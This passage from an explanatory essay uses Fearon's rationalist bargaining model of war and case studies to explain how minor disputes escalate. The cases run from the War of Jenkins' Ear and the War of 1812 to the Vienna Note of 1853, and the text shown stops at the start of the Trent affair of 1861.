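# How minor disputes between rivals escalate: misperception, pretext and slow signals, from the age of sail to AI developers

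## What a minor dispute is, and why war over one is puzzling

A minor dispute between states is a quarrel over something that matters much less to each side than the war or rupture it could lead to. It might concern a strip of border, a seized ship or an insult to an envoy. Many end in a payment, an apology or silence. Some have ended in wars that did both sides far more harm than the object was worth, and historians, political scientists and economists have tried to explain why. The same question now applies to companies that train and release advanced AI models, which quarrel with one another and with governments, sometimes over matters much smaller than the break they risk.

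Who is in a dispute matters as much as what it is about. Rivals expect to compete again, so each treats the current dispute as evidence about the next one. Escalation is any step that raises the stakes or the means used, intentionally or not. Some researchers prefer to judge a step by its results. *What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) codes the events of 475 international crises and examines whether each kind of action tended to lengthen or shorten the crisis. By that measure, a threat that makes the other side back down counts as calming, even if it looked alarming at the time.

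### The bargaining range

Leaders know before a war starts that it will take lives and money. The political scientist James Fearon built a theory on that fact in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states fight over a province and one of them ends up with it. Both would have been better off agreeing to that outcome beforehand, without losing the lives and money. This is true even if the winner thinks the war was worth it, because it could have had the province without the casualties. The puzzle is what stops leaders from reaching such a settlement before they fight.

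Familiar answers leave that question open. No world government exists to stop states from using force, which explains why they can fight but not why they would choose war over a less destructive method. It is also not enough to say that each side expected to gain more than it lost, because a bargain might have given both even more.

Fearon expressed this in a simple model. States A and B dispute something they can divide, worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. In the same units, A loses a from the war itself and B loses b. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. These add up to 1 − (a + b), which is less than 1, so the two sides can divide the disputed thing in a way that gives each more than it expects from war. Any division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is better for both sides than fighting. These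 divisions are called the bargaining range.

The result rests on three assumptions. First, there is a single true probability of victory, even if the two states estimate it differently. Second, leaders do not prefer an even chance of getting everything or nothing to being sure of half. Third, the states can divide the thing in dispute, or one can compensate the other for it. Slantchev (2014) derives the same range in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, and adds that even a state certain to lose keeps some bargaining power, because it can still inflict losses on the victor.

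The costs a and b are measured relative to the stakes. Fearon notes that when two states have little to win from each other, these costs are large even if neither expects much damage. The bargaining range is therefore wider when the stakes are smaller, so minor disputes should be the easiest to settle.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical dispute, two rivals claim an object worth 10 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses of 20 whether it won or lost. The expected value of fighting is 5 − 20 = −15 for each side, while giving the object away is worth 0. Each side would do better to surrender than to fight, so the bargaining range, meaning the divisions both sides prefer to war, covers every possible division.

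Rivals usually care about more than the object itself. Whoever prevails may also gain a reputation that makes other opponents, and the same opponent next year, press it less. If that reputation is worth 100, the stake is now 110. Fighting is worth 55 − 20 = 35, which is better than surrendering but worse than an even split, worth 55. Each side needs at least 35, so any division that gives one side between 35 and 75 suits both. Reputation therefore explains why neither side simply gives way, but not yet why they fight instead of dividing the stake.

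A reputation is harder to divide than an object. The example assumes that the terms can share out the credit, for instance through simultaneous withdrawals or wording that lets each side claim it held firm. Where rivals cannot find such terms, the range of deals both would accept is narrower than the one calculated. The example has also so far left out the uncertainty on which reputation depends. Outsiders draw conclusions from a state's conduct only because they cannot see directly how much it would bear. Fearon mentions that some writers explain the US interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way, with a leader fighting even when he expects to lose more than he gains, because a deal might persuade others that using force would demand more than he is willing to bear.

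### Private information, and why talk may not help

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. Suppose one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether a war would cost its rival 10 or 50. A tough rival, whose cost is 10, expects 55 − 10 = 45 from fighting and accepts nothing less. A weak rival, whose cost is 50, expects only 55 − 50 = 5 and accepts an offer of 5. The side making the offer still faces a cost of 20. Only offers of 5 and 45 are worth considering, because anything in between gives a weak rival more than it needs and a tough one too little.

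| Offer to the rival | Result if the rival is weak | Result if the rival is tough |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Peace; the offering side keeps 65 | Peace; the offering side keeps 65 |
| 5 | Peace; the offering side keeps 105 | War, worth 35 to the offering side |

If w is the chance that the rival is weak, the low offer is worth 105w + 35(1 − w), or 35 + 70w. That exceeds the certain 65 once w passes 3/7, about 43 per cent. At an even chance the low offer is worth 70 on average and brings war half the time. The offering side makes no error in taking this risk, since it knows the rival may be tough and the low offer is still worth more on average. Yet if war comes, the two sides can expect 35 and 45, when a division of 60 and 50 would have left both better off. Fearon proves more generally that, under broad conditions, a state does best with a demand that carries some chance of war if it cannot learn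 its opponent's costs and its own costs are not too high.

Asking a rival whether it is tough would not help, because both kinds of rival would say yes and the listener would learn nothing. A weak rival that passes for tough receives 45 instead of 5, so it gains 40 from a successful bluff. In Fearon's model, announcements that a rival can make without losing anything change neither the demand nor the risk of war.

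He finds the same difficulty in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Russia had good reason to sound determined whether or not it was, and the warning had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

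A signal is informative only if a bluffer would lose too much by sending it. In the worked example, a weak rival would have to lose more than 40. Building weapons, mobilising troops or risking a leader's standing at home can meet that test. Fearon points out that such acts often work because they create a real danger of war, so trying to prove resolve can start the war it was meant to prevent.

Sometimes a state gains more by hiding its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. The two estimates could not both be right, and such optimism can eliminate the bargaining range. If each side in the example were sure of winning, each would value the war at 90, and no division of 110 gives both of them 90. Japan could not easily correct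 the Russian view, because Russian leaders had no reason to believe its boasts and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

It is less clear how often this mechanism causes wars. If it were common, we would expect leaders who met firm resistance to conclude that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning that way in a crisis, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight.

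### Bargains that will not hold

Rivals who know everything about each other may still fight if one cannot trust the other to keep a bargain. This commitment problem can make even a small concession dangerous, because it can open the way to larger demands. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, a main reason was that the Finns did not trust him to stop there. Fearon thinks it possible that Stalin's inability to commit himself to making no further demands contributed to the Winter War, which neither side wanted.

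*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. A side that is about to become stronger would have to promise to be generous later, when it will have good reason to break that promise. Its opponent foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage. In Fearon's version, the opponent fears the peace it would later have to accept more than it fears an attack.

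An advantage to striking first also makes bargains hard to keep. With 110 at stake and combined war costs of 40, any division leaves at least one side better off attacking if a side's chance of winning is more than about 36 percentage points higher when it attacks than when it waits to be attacked. With only the object at stake, no first-strike advantage could be large enough to have this effect, because the combined costs are four times the object's value.

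Some objects, such as a throne, look impossible to share. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. Powell argues that even if the object can't be shared, the rivals could toss a coin with the same odds as the war. For an object worth 10, each would then expect 5 instead of −15. The obstacle is that the loser of the toss may refuse to hand the object over, which is again a commitment problem.

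Slantchev observes that peace can be expensive too. Suppose each rival had to spend more than 20 over the years to guard an even split of the 110, and a war would end that expense for good. Fighting would then be the better choice, even if neither rival had any secrets from the other.

### Four routes to escalation

The model treats each state as one rational decision-maker. Real disputes pass through ministers, dispatches and newspapers, where they can escalate through misperception, pretext, late or garbled messages, or the harm a state would suffer by backing down. A single dispute may involve several of these causes.

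Misperception is a false belief about the other side's intentions, strength or likely response. It is broader than a lack of information, because a leader can have the evidence and misread it. If the evidence supports only a one-in-five chance that the rival in the example is weak, the high offer is better, worth 65 against 49 for the low offer. A leader who believes the chance is nine in ten makes the low offer anyway, and probably gets a war that accurate beliefs would have avoided. Misperception becomes a spiral when each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression and responds to them.

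A government that uses a minor dispute as a pretext has a larger aim. It cites the dispute to justify an action it wants for other reasons, so a concession on the dispute will not satisfy it. If a government complains about an object worth 10 but wants a province, calculations about the object are irrelevant, and Fearon's puzzle applies to the province instead.

Messages can fail even between governments that understand each other well and want to settle. An offer that both sides prefer to war does no good if it arrives after the fleet has sailed, or if a clerk has altered its meaning. Faster and more accurate communication helps with this problem but does much less to prevent bluffing, because governments can use it to send false claims of resolve too.

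Backing down becomes more damaging to a leader as the dispute goes on. Suppose both leaders have publicly claimed at least 60 of the 110, and each would lose 25 by accepting less (an audience cost, if the leader's own public imposes it). An even split is now worth 55 − 25 = 30 to each, less than the 35 they expect from war. A division of 60 and 50 satisfies one leader but leaves the other with 25. The bargaining range has vanished, although the object, the odds and the damage from war have not changed.

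### Do wars happen by accident?

Many scholars and officials argue that leaders choose wars rather than stumble into them through misreadings and late dispatches. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that few conflicts in history broke out without a policymaker's authorisation, and that leaders often hold back when an incident gives them cause to strike. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US policymakers did not retaliate after Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane. In 2024, neither the deaths of three US soldiers in a strike by an Iranian-backed group nor Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel set off a full-scale war at the time.

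Quackenbush (2023) discusses the First World War, long the standard example of an accidental war. Modern research points to deliberate choices, yet theories of deterrence, bargaining and spirals still assume that accidental wars occur. The disagreement matters in practice. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing on the defence of Taiwan, warn that governments afraid of accidental war may act so tentatively that they signal weakness and erode deterrence. But a government that underrates the danger of misreading may issue the threat that provokes its rival. Douglass and colleagues found that their crisis data supported neither the classic deterrence model nor the classic spiral model, which offers little support for applying a single rule to all crises.

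The objection is sound against the idea that wars start with nobody in charge, but weaker against misperception. An authorisation shows that a leader chose a step, but not what the leader expected to follow. The war in the worked example is both chosen and unwanted, because the side that makes the low offer chooses to risk a war it does not want. Accident in the strict sense may play a larger role once fighting has begun. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a conventional war that can inadvertently turn into a nuclear exchange.

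Telling these explanations apart requires evidence of what leaders believed and when. Public statements are poor evidence because leaders write them with blame in mind. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation, partly so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. Private papers are better evidence, especially where they show how leaders reacted to new information. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, when ministers became more willing to fight as they became surer of Hitler's aims. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. Better information made war more likely in this case, whereas it should have made war less likely if British misperception were the cause.

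| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Force that no leader authorised, followed by attempts to recall it | Orders from the top before the first shot |
| Misperception | Private forecasts of the rival's response that proved wrong | Leaders who understood the likely response and went ahead |
| Pretext | Plans older than the incident; demands drafted so that the rival would refuse | Acceptance of redress when the rival offered it |
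| Late or garbled messages | A warning or offer sent before the decisive order and read after it | No attempt to change course once the true message arrived |
| Cost of reversing | A private wish to settle beside a public refusal | Refusal of terms that would have cost the leader nothing at home |

Even a full archive may not settle why one particular dispute became a war. Fearon concedes that private information and the lack of anyone to enforce agreements are constant features of international politics, so they cannot by themselves explain why some disputes ended in war and others did not. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that if uncertainty causes war, explaining why a particular war broke out is almost like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. Comparing many disputes can still show what makes war more likely, provided the comparison includes disputes that were settled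 peacefully. The Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* warns against studying only the disputes that led to war, and this warning applies to all the evidence in the table. Late dispatches and proud ministers may have been just as common in the disputes that did not.

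## 1739 to 1815: disputes when messages took weeks

Before the telegraph, a government's message travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. A letter between London and Madrid took two or three weeks, and one between London and Washington often took five or six. Britain clashed with Spain over trade and shipping in the 1730s and again in 1789, and with the United States in the years before 1812. Slow news mattered little in the 1730s dispute but a great deal in the one with the United States.

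### The War of Jenkins' Ear

In April 1731 a Spanish coastguard ship stopped the British brig *Rebecca* on its way home from Jamaica. Spain allowed foreigners very little trade with its American colonies, and its coastguards searched British ships for smuggled goods. The boarding party cut off an ear of the captain, Robert Jenkins. He was back in London by June, so the news took about two months to arrive. British officials complained to the governor of Havana, and the matter was then almost forgotten for nearly seven years.

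In 1738 merchants were petitioning Parliament about new seizures. They wanted Spain to stop searching British ships on the open sea, but Spanish ministers believed, often correctly, that those ships were smuggling. Opponents of the prime minister, Sir Robert Walpole, also took up Jenkins's old injury, and the Commons ordered Jenkins to appear in March. In the popular story he held up the ear in a jar, though it is uncertain whether he attended.

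Walpole wanted a settlement, and in January 1739 Britain and Spain signed the Convention of El Pardo. Spain agreed to pay £95,000 for British losses, and commissioners were to discuss the right of search later. Philip V of Spain also claimed £68,000 from the South Sea Company, a British firm with a contract to sell enslaved Africans in Spanish America. He reserved the right to suspend that contract if the company did not pay. The company refused because it had its own claims against Spain for property seized in earlier wars.

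If both sides had paid, the net transfer would have been only £27,000. Money is easy to divide, so Fearon's puzzle fully applies here. The governments lacked a way to make the promises hold. Walpole had signed for Britain but could not easily make the company pay, and the Commons had approved the convention by only 28 votes, which left him little room for further concessions. In March his government cancelled an order for its Mediterranean squadron to return home. British ministers meant this partly as a precaution, but Spanish ministers saw it as a threat and became less willing to pay Britain while its warships were still close to their coast. Spain let the deadline pass and suspended the company's contract. Britain authorised reprisals in July and declared war in October.

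Faster couriers would probably not have saved the convention. The two governments had months to exchange letters about the payments, and each knew what the other was demanding.

### Nootka Sound

In 1789 the viceroy of Mexico sent a naval officer, Esteban José Martínez, to occupy Nootka Sound, a harbour on the west coast of what is now Vancouver Island. Spain claimed the whole coast and feared that Russia would settle there first. Martínez met British fur traders instead. One captain, James Colnett, said he had come to set up a trading post. The two men quarrelled, and in July Martínez seized Colnett's ship and another owned by the same investors and sent them to Mexico. He had instructions to uphold Spain's claim, but he could not ask Madrid first whether seizing the ships was worth a war with Britain.

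The first, incomplete reports reached London in January 1790, about six months later. In April one of the investors, John Meares, arrived with his own version. He said he had already bought land and put up a building at Nootka. William Pitt's government demanded satisfaction and began to mobilise the fleet. Besides compensation, it wanted British subjects to be free to trade and settle on coasts that Spain claimed but did not occupy.

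Spain's answer depended on France, its ally by treaty. Alone, Spain had little hope of beating the Royal Navy, but the French and Spanish fleets together might have beaten it. France was in the second year of its revolution, and in May the National Assembly debated whether the king could still take the country to war. In August it voted to arm ships, but on terms Spain could not rely on. Spain had already promised in July to restore the ships and pay for the losses, and in October it signed a convention conceding most of what Pitt wanted.

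The dispute began with news that was half a year old, but it ended without fighting. Once the news reached Europe, London and Madrid could exchange offers within weeks, and both could follow the debates in Paris. In terms of the bargaining model, the French votes gave both sides the same evidence about who would win a war, so Spain had less reason to overestimate its chances and Britain had less reason to doubt that Spain would give way.

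### Agents acting without orders

Martínez's position was common. Events could overtake a government's strict orders to a distant officer, but an officer left free to decide might commit the government to a policy it had never chosen. The government could disavow him, but only months later, and its rival had reason to doubt the disavowal because a government that had secretly approved the act would also disavow it.

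British agents caused two such crises with the United States. In June 1807 HMS *Leopard* stopped the American warship *Chesapeake* off Virginia to look for deserters. The British admiral at Halifax had ordered the search without asking London. When the American captain refused, the *Leopard* fired three broadsides, killing three sailors and wounding sixteen, according to Springer's *The Causes of the War of 1812* (2017). The British took four men off the ship. Only one was a genuine deserter, according to American Heritage's *If Only Mr. Madison Had Waited*. The two governments took four years to agree on reparations.

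Two years later, a British diplomat's attempt at peace gave Britain and the United States new reasons to suspect each other of bad faith. David Erskine, the British minister in Washington, was negotiating over the Orders in Council, Britain's limits on neutral trade with France and French-controlled territories. In April 1809 he exceeded his instructions and told the Americans that Britain would withdraw the Orders. The United States reopened trade, and Thomas Jefferson, who had just left the presidency, wrote to his successor, James Madison, that American firmness had forced England to give way. London disavowed Erskine, and in August the Americans cut off trade again. The British foreign secretary, George Canning, insisted that if Erskine had shown the Americans his instructions, they must have known he was exceeding them. The American naval officer and historian Mahan prints this charge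 among the papers on the affair in *Sea Power in its Relations to the War of 1812*.

David Nickles, a historian of the telegraph in diplomacy, argues that slow communication could also help because it gave governments time to calm down. After the attack on the *Chesapeake*, Jefferson chose to restrict trade rather than fight, though his main reason was that the country was not ready for war.

### What each side believed in 1812

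Britain defended the Orders in Council as retaliation for Napoleon's Berlin and Milan Decrees, which punished neutral ships for trading with Britain. American shipowners lost vessels to both powers. In May 1810 Congress reopened trade with both and promised that if one dropped its restrictions, the United States would stop trading with the other unless it did the same. That August Napoleon's foreign minister wrote that the decrees were revoked, subject to conditions. French seizures continued, but Madison treated the letter as a real repeal, and by March 1811 the United States had closed its market to British goods.

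Madison's government was telling Britain that the French repeal was beyond doubt while privately pressing France to confirm it. Admitting the mistake would have weakened his case against the Orders, so he too had a reason not to back down.

British ministers said, with good evidence, that the French decrees were still in force. They also believed that the United States would not fight. Jonathan Russell, the American chargé d'affaires in London, reported early in 1812 that ministers thought the five or six thousand troops in Canada were enough to hold it. In March Lord Castlereagh, the new foreign secretary, told him that the war preparations in America looked like party politics. Russell thought his own country was partly to blame, because it had a reputation for "saying so much and doing so little". Mahan's extracts from the letters show that British ministers had learned to discount American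 threats after years in which no action followed them.

The Americans misjudged London too. Their minister had left in early 1811, and Madison sent no replacement of the same rank. Russell saw that the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, still had a majority and reported that there was no hope of the Orders being repealed. Henry Adams, in *History of the United States of America*, thought that an abler diplomat with better connections would have noticed how fast Perceval's position was weakening. Manufacturers and workers blamed the Orders for the loss of the American market, and Parliament received many petitions. On 10 April Castlereagh wrote to the British minister in Washington with an offer: if the United States reopened trade, Britain would stop issuing the licences that let its own merchants trade with the enemy, and would rely on strict blockades. On 21 April the government promised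 to drop the Orders as soon as France published an unconditional repeal of its decrees. A week later Perceval gave in to demands for a parliamentary inquiry.

On 11 May a man with a private grievance shot Perceval dead in the lobby of the Commons, and Britain had no settled government until 8 June. On 16 June the Commons debated a motion to repeal the Orders. According to Hansard, George Rose of the Board of Trade was still arguing that repealing them would do the country more harm than keeping them. Later in the debate, Castlereagh announced that the government would suspend the Orders.

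### A retreat under cover of a false document

The British government needed a way to reverse itself without appearing to have been forced. France accidentally gave it one. In May the American minister in Paris asked for formal proof that the decrees no longer applied to American ships. The French foreign minister showed him a decree dated April 1811 that nobody outside the French government seems to have seen before. Russell passed it to Castlereagh on 20 May. Castlereagh called it a trick, and Russell privately agreed that it looked like fraud.

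The British government used the French decree anyway. In its Order of 23 June (text in Hansard, *HL Deb 24 April 1812 vol 22 cc853-7*), it said the decree did not meet the conditions set in April, but revoked the Orders for American ships from 1 August, giving the restoration of normal trade as its reason. Ministers could therefore tell the British public that they were being generous. Russell wrote on 30 June that without the decree, ministers would have had to admit defeat. He thought the United States had won without a war, but it had already been at war for twelve days.

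Historians differ on why Britain yielded. Adams mainly credits fear of an American war. Mahan stresses that the British army in Spain needed American grain, and quotes Russell's view that ministers feared losing trade more than they feared American arms. On either account, American pressure was working by the time Congress voted.

### The timing rule

A government's concession can prevent a rival from starting a war only if it arrives before the rival acts, so the government must send it early enough to allow for the time the message takes to travel. A concession that arrives later may still help to end the war.

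The value of d for 1812 has to come from recorded journeys. American Heritage dates Madison's proclamation accepting the French repeal to 2 November 1810, and Adams records that the American minister in London had the news on 11 December, 39 days later. Ships going west usually took longer because the prevailing winds were against them. News of the British repeal of 23 June 1812 fits this pattern. It reached Washington only in August, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The United States Declares War on Britain in 1812*, so it took at least 39 days. The table also gives the result for a passage of 21 days, which would have been very fast.

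| Time from London to Washington | Last departure to arrive before Madison's war message of 1 June | Last departure to arrive before the declaration of war on 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 39 days | 22 April | 9 May |
| 21 days | 10 May | 27 May |

At the ordinary speed, 9 May was the last useful date for the repeal, more than five weeks before Castlereagh's announcement. Perceval was still alive that day, and news of his assassination, at 39 days, would have reached Washington on 19 June, the day after the declaration of war. The weeks Britain spent without a settled government after his death mattered only if a fast ship was available, though they often appear in accounts of how peace was missed. Even with a fast ship, ministers would have had to act by 27 May, a week after Russell gave them the French decree.

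The British promise of 21 April, by contrast, could have reached Madison around 30 May, about two days before he asked Congress to consider war. Castlereagh's offer of 10 April could have arrived even earlier. Neither met the American demand. The promise depended on a French repeal that Madison claimed had already happened and Britain said had not. If Britain had instead repealed the Orders outright on 21 April, the news could also have arrived before Madison's message, but with no allowance for a storm or for time to persuade Congress. Adams thought the concessions would have worked if Britain had made them three months earlier, which allows much more time than the rule requires.

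The sender has a similar problem, because it does not know how much time it has. With a 39-day passage, the newest American news in London on 16 June was from about 8 May, so Castlereagh could not know that Madison had sent his message or that the House of Representatives had voted for war on 4 June. A British question and an American answer would have taken 78 days, so ministers had to decide before they could find out.

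*If Only Mr. Madison Had Waited* argues that delaying the declaration of war by two months might have avoided the War of 1812. But Madison did not know that a British concession was coming, and Russell's reports gave him little reason to expect one.

### Did slow news cause the war?

Madison later said that if the Americans had known of the British concession, the declaration of war "would have been stayed" and negotiations would have resumed with new hope. He had good reason to remember it that way, because the war had gone badly. British troops had burned Washington, and the peace treaty had changed little.

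The votes in Congress give his remark some support. The House voted for war by 79 to 49, but the Senate by only 19 to 13. If three senators had changed sides, the vote would have been tied and the declaration would have failed, because the vice president, who normally breaks ties, had died in April. The Senate had also come within one vote of authorising only a limited naval war. The Council on Foreign Relations essay concludes that many who voted for war might have voted differently if they had known what was happening in London.

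A private letter from Madison to Jefferson, dated 25 May and reproduced in 1812now's *May 25 1812 Madison's Puzzling Business* (2012), weakly supports the same conclusion. In it, Madison discussed a proposal to fight Britain and France at the same time. He thought its one serious advantage was that it might end the disputes with one or the other sooner, and he doubted even that. If Madison judged war by whether it would settle these disputes, he would have had reason to pause if Britain had just conceded the main one. The letter doesn't show how much the Orders alone mattered to him.

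The main evidence against Madison is what he did after the declaration of war. In late June his government told Russell to offer an armistice only if Britain gave up both the Orders and impressment, the practice of forcing sailors into the Royal Navy. In August the governor of Canada, Sir George Prevost, heard that Britain had repealed the Orders and proposed a truce. Henry Dearborn, the senior American general, accepted it for his part of the frontier, but Madison refused to confirm it while impressment continued. By the test set out earlier for late messages, this suggests that he had reasons to fight besides the Orders.

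Impressment was a serious reason for the War of 1812. Britain claimed the right to take its subjects off American merchant ships, did not accept that they could become American citizens, and often took men born in the United States. As many as 10,000 American sailors may have served in the Royal Navy against their will. The repeal of the Orders in Council did not end impressment.

Madison's refusal to stop the war in August shows that the repeal was not enough to end it, but is much weaker evidence about whether the same news in May would have prevented it. In early June, senators who wanted to wait had only to vote no. By August, Madison would have had to call off a war he had asked for, with impressment unresolved, while he still expected his armies to take Upper Canada. He had more to lose by stopping the war than he would have had by delaying it. He also had reason to distrust the repeal,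 because it would lapse if the United States did not promptly lift its restrictions on British ships and trade, and Britain reserved the right to restore the Orders.

Springer takes the objection further, arguing that the United States saw a chance to seize Canada while Britain was busy with Napoleon, and that its leaders used public anger over shipping to bring the country to war. On this view, the Orders were largely a pretext, and the dispute would be what the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow describes as a crisis in which leaders want war and look for a justification. Some Americans certainly wanted Canada. Henry Clay, the Speaker of the House, boasted that the Kentucky militia could take Montreal and Upper Canada alone.

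The invasion of Canada is weaker evidence of that motive than it looks. The United States had about two dozen naval ships to Britain's six hundred, so it could not attack Britain across the Atlantic. Mahan points out that Canada was the only place where it could attack on land, whatever it was fighting for. The lack of preparation also counts against a long-planned conquest. Congress refused to build new frigates in January, and in June the army had fewer than 7,000 men apart from the new recruits.

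Earlier news would most likely have prevented a declaration of war in June 1812, because so few votes decided it. But impressment would have continued, and another incident like the *Chesapeake* affair could have brought the two countries back to the point of war a year later. The peace treaty signed on 24 December 1814 did not mention impressment, and the practice died out when the war against Napoleon ended. News of the treaty also travelled slowly, and British and American armies fought the battle of New Orleans on 8 January 1815, fifteen days after the signing.

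## 1853 to 1870: disputes as the telegraph spread

The electric telegraph came into public use in Europe in the 1840s, and within a generation governments could exchange messages in hours instead of the days or weeks couriers had taken. But the lines spread unevenly, and in 1857 a report of the great rebellion in India took 40 days to travel from Lucknow to Trieste, the nearest telegraph station, according to TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics*. Ships had carried news from Washington to London as quickly in 1810.

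In 1853 the telegraph connected most of the governments quarrelling over the Christians of the Ottoman Empire, but the lines did not reach Constantinople, the Ottoman capital. Britain and the United States had no working cable between them when they nearly went to war in 1861. France and Prussia had the telegraph throughout their dispute of 1870. The disputes of 1853 and 1870 ended in war, while the 1861 dispute, in which messages travelled most slowly, ended in peace. That alone proves little, because the three disputes differed in many ways besides the speed of messages.

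### The case against speed

In *Under the Wire*, Nickles (2003) uses the crisis of 1812, the *Trent* affair of 1861 and a German telegram of 1917 to examine how the telegraph changed diplomacy. He argues that it shortened the time for reflection, because ministers who received news within hours felt they had to answer just as quickly. It also weakened ambassadors, who lost much of their freedom to delay or soften instructions once their governments could correct them daily. And it let public anger build while a crisis was still under way, since newspapers had the news almost as soon as ministers did.

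Officials of the time made similar complaints. TheArticle quotes the senior official at the British Foreign Office from 1854 to 1873, who thought the telegraph tempted his colleagues to answer offhand "points which had much better be considered". Sir Horace Rumbold, a British ambassador in Vienna, deplored the "telegraphic demoralisation" of diplomats who once had to act for themselves.

These men had a stake in the matter, since the telegraph reduced their importance. There is also a case for speed, because faster orders might have restrained Martínez at Nootka Sound or the British admiral at Halifax. A minister who receives a telegram can still take a week to answer it.

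### The Vienna Note, 1853

Catholic and Orthodox clergy had long quarrelled over custody of Christian shrines in Palestine, which the Ottomans ruled. France supported the Catholics and Russia the Orthodox. In February 1853 Tsar Nicholas I sent Prince Menshikov to Constantinople to seek a settlement favourable to the Orthodox. Menshikov also demanded a formal agreement giving Russia the right to protect the Orthodox Church throughout the Ottoman Empire. By late May the Ottoman ministers considered the shrine dispute settled but refused the wider demand.

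The shrines were a minor dispute, but the right of protection was a serious one because it would have let a foreign ruler intervene on behalf of a large part of the Sultan's subjects. The Soviet historian Mikhail Pokrovsky compared it to allowing the Muslim Tatars of Kazan to complain to a foreign ruler about the tsar.

Menshikov left on 21 May. On 29 May Nicholas told his ambassador in Vienna that if the Ottomans did not sign, he would occupy Moldavia and Wallachia, two principalities that paid tribute to the Sultan. British and French warships anchored near the Dardanelles in June, and Russian troops entered the principalities on 2 July. In a circular that Benjamin Disraeli raised in the Commons on 11 July, according to Hansard, Russia blamed the occupation as much on the warships as on the Sultan's refusal. But Nicholas had threatened the occupation before the warships arrived, which counts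 against reading these events as a spiral.

The Austrian government, which wanted neither a war nor a Russian army on the Danube, tried to find wording that Russia and the Ottomans would both sign. The British foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, later described this effort to the Lords, as recorded in Hansard's *Russia and the Porte* (the Porte was the Ottoman government). French officials had combined Menshikov's last note with the Ottoman reply. At the end of July the Austrian foreign minister and the envoys of Britain, France and Prussia agreed on a version, the Vienna Note, and sent it to St Petersburg and Constantinople at the same time. London then proposed changing two words. Vienna telegraphed the change to St Petersburg, and Russia accepted it by telegraph. News of the acceptance went to the Ottomans by telegraph as far as Belgrade and by courier from there.

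In the Note, the Sultan would promise to stay faithful to "the letter and to the spirit" of his treaties with Russia on the protection of the Christian religion. In the treaty of 1774, an earlier sultan had promised to protect that religion himself. The Note did not make clear whether Russia could supervise how the Sultan kept his promise. The mediators thought it left the Sultan independent, but the tsar thought it gave Russia what Menshikov had asked for.

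On 14 August an Ottoman council refused to accept the Note unchanged. It wanted the text to name the Sultan's government as the protector and to drop the words crediting the tsars with securing the Church's privileges. Reshid Pasha, the Ottoman foreign minister, objected to identifying a foreign sovereign with one sect of the Sultan's subjects. The Spectator, a London weekly, found his argument perfectly sensible.

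Russia rejected the changes on 7 September. Its foreign minister, Count Nesselrode, had an analysis drawn up to explain the rejection, in which he argued that Russia had a right to see the Sultan's promise carried out. The analysis leaked, and London newspapers were printing it by 24 September. It gave the Note the meaning the Ottomans had feared and the mediators had denied. Britain and France could no longer press the Sultan to sign. The Spectator concluded that the mediators must have been "either dupes or accomplices".

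A vague text can save face when both sides accept the same outcome and differ only over how to describe it, but Russia and the Ottoman Empire wanted different outcomes. The Vienna Note concealed that difference, which would probably have resurfaced with the first complaint about the treatment of an Orthodox bishop. Signing it might still have gained time. The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported on 17 September 1853 that Russia was offering to leave the principalities once the Sultan signed the original text.

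The uneven spread of the telegraph made matters worse. The mediators and Russia could settle changes within days, so the tsar had committed himself to a supposedly final text before the Ottomans answered. Any change they requested then required him to give way to the weaker party. He had accepted London's two words, although Nesselrode wrote that Russia fully understood the difference they made. According to the same issue of The Spectator, he refused the Ottoman changes because a party to the dispute had proposed them.

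Nickles's point about ambassadors looks weaker in this case. Britain's ambassador, Lord Stratford de Redcliffe, was far enough from London to have real freedom, and historians still disagree about whether he used it for peace. A British naval officer claimed that Stratford officially advised the Ottomans to accept the Note but told their war minister at a ball that he thought it unacceptable. No other source confirms the story. Russian leaders wrongly assumed that the Ottoman refusal was Stratford's work. *Appendix I*, a supplement published by Cambridge University Press, traces this error to their belief that the Ottomans could not have decided to refuse on their own. They would have had less reason to blame Stratford if London had controlled him more closely.

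Public anger also grew without the telegraph. At the end of August, placards in Constantinople called on the Sultan to go to war, and in September a group of religious scholars told him to fight or abdicate. The Karlsruher Zeitung, a German newspaper, printed that news as a "telegraphic despatch" eleven days after its date. The Ottomans declared war in October. Britain and France joined them in March 1854, in what became the Crimean War.

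### The Trent affair, 1861

During the American Civil War, the Confederacy, the slave states that had left the United States, sent two envoys to seek recognition from Britain and France. The envoys, James Mason and John Slidell, boarded the British mail steamer *Trent* at Havana. On 8 November 1861 Captain Charles Wilkes of the US Navy stopped the ship, took the two men and their secretaries off, and let it continue. Wilkes acted without orders. He had read about the envoys' plans in a newspaper in Cuba, consulted his law books and decided that the men themselves counted as contraband.

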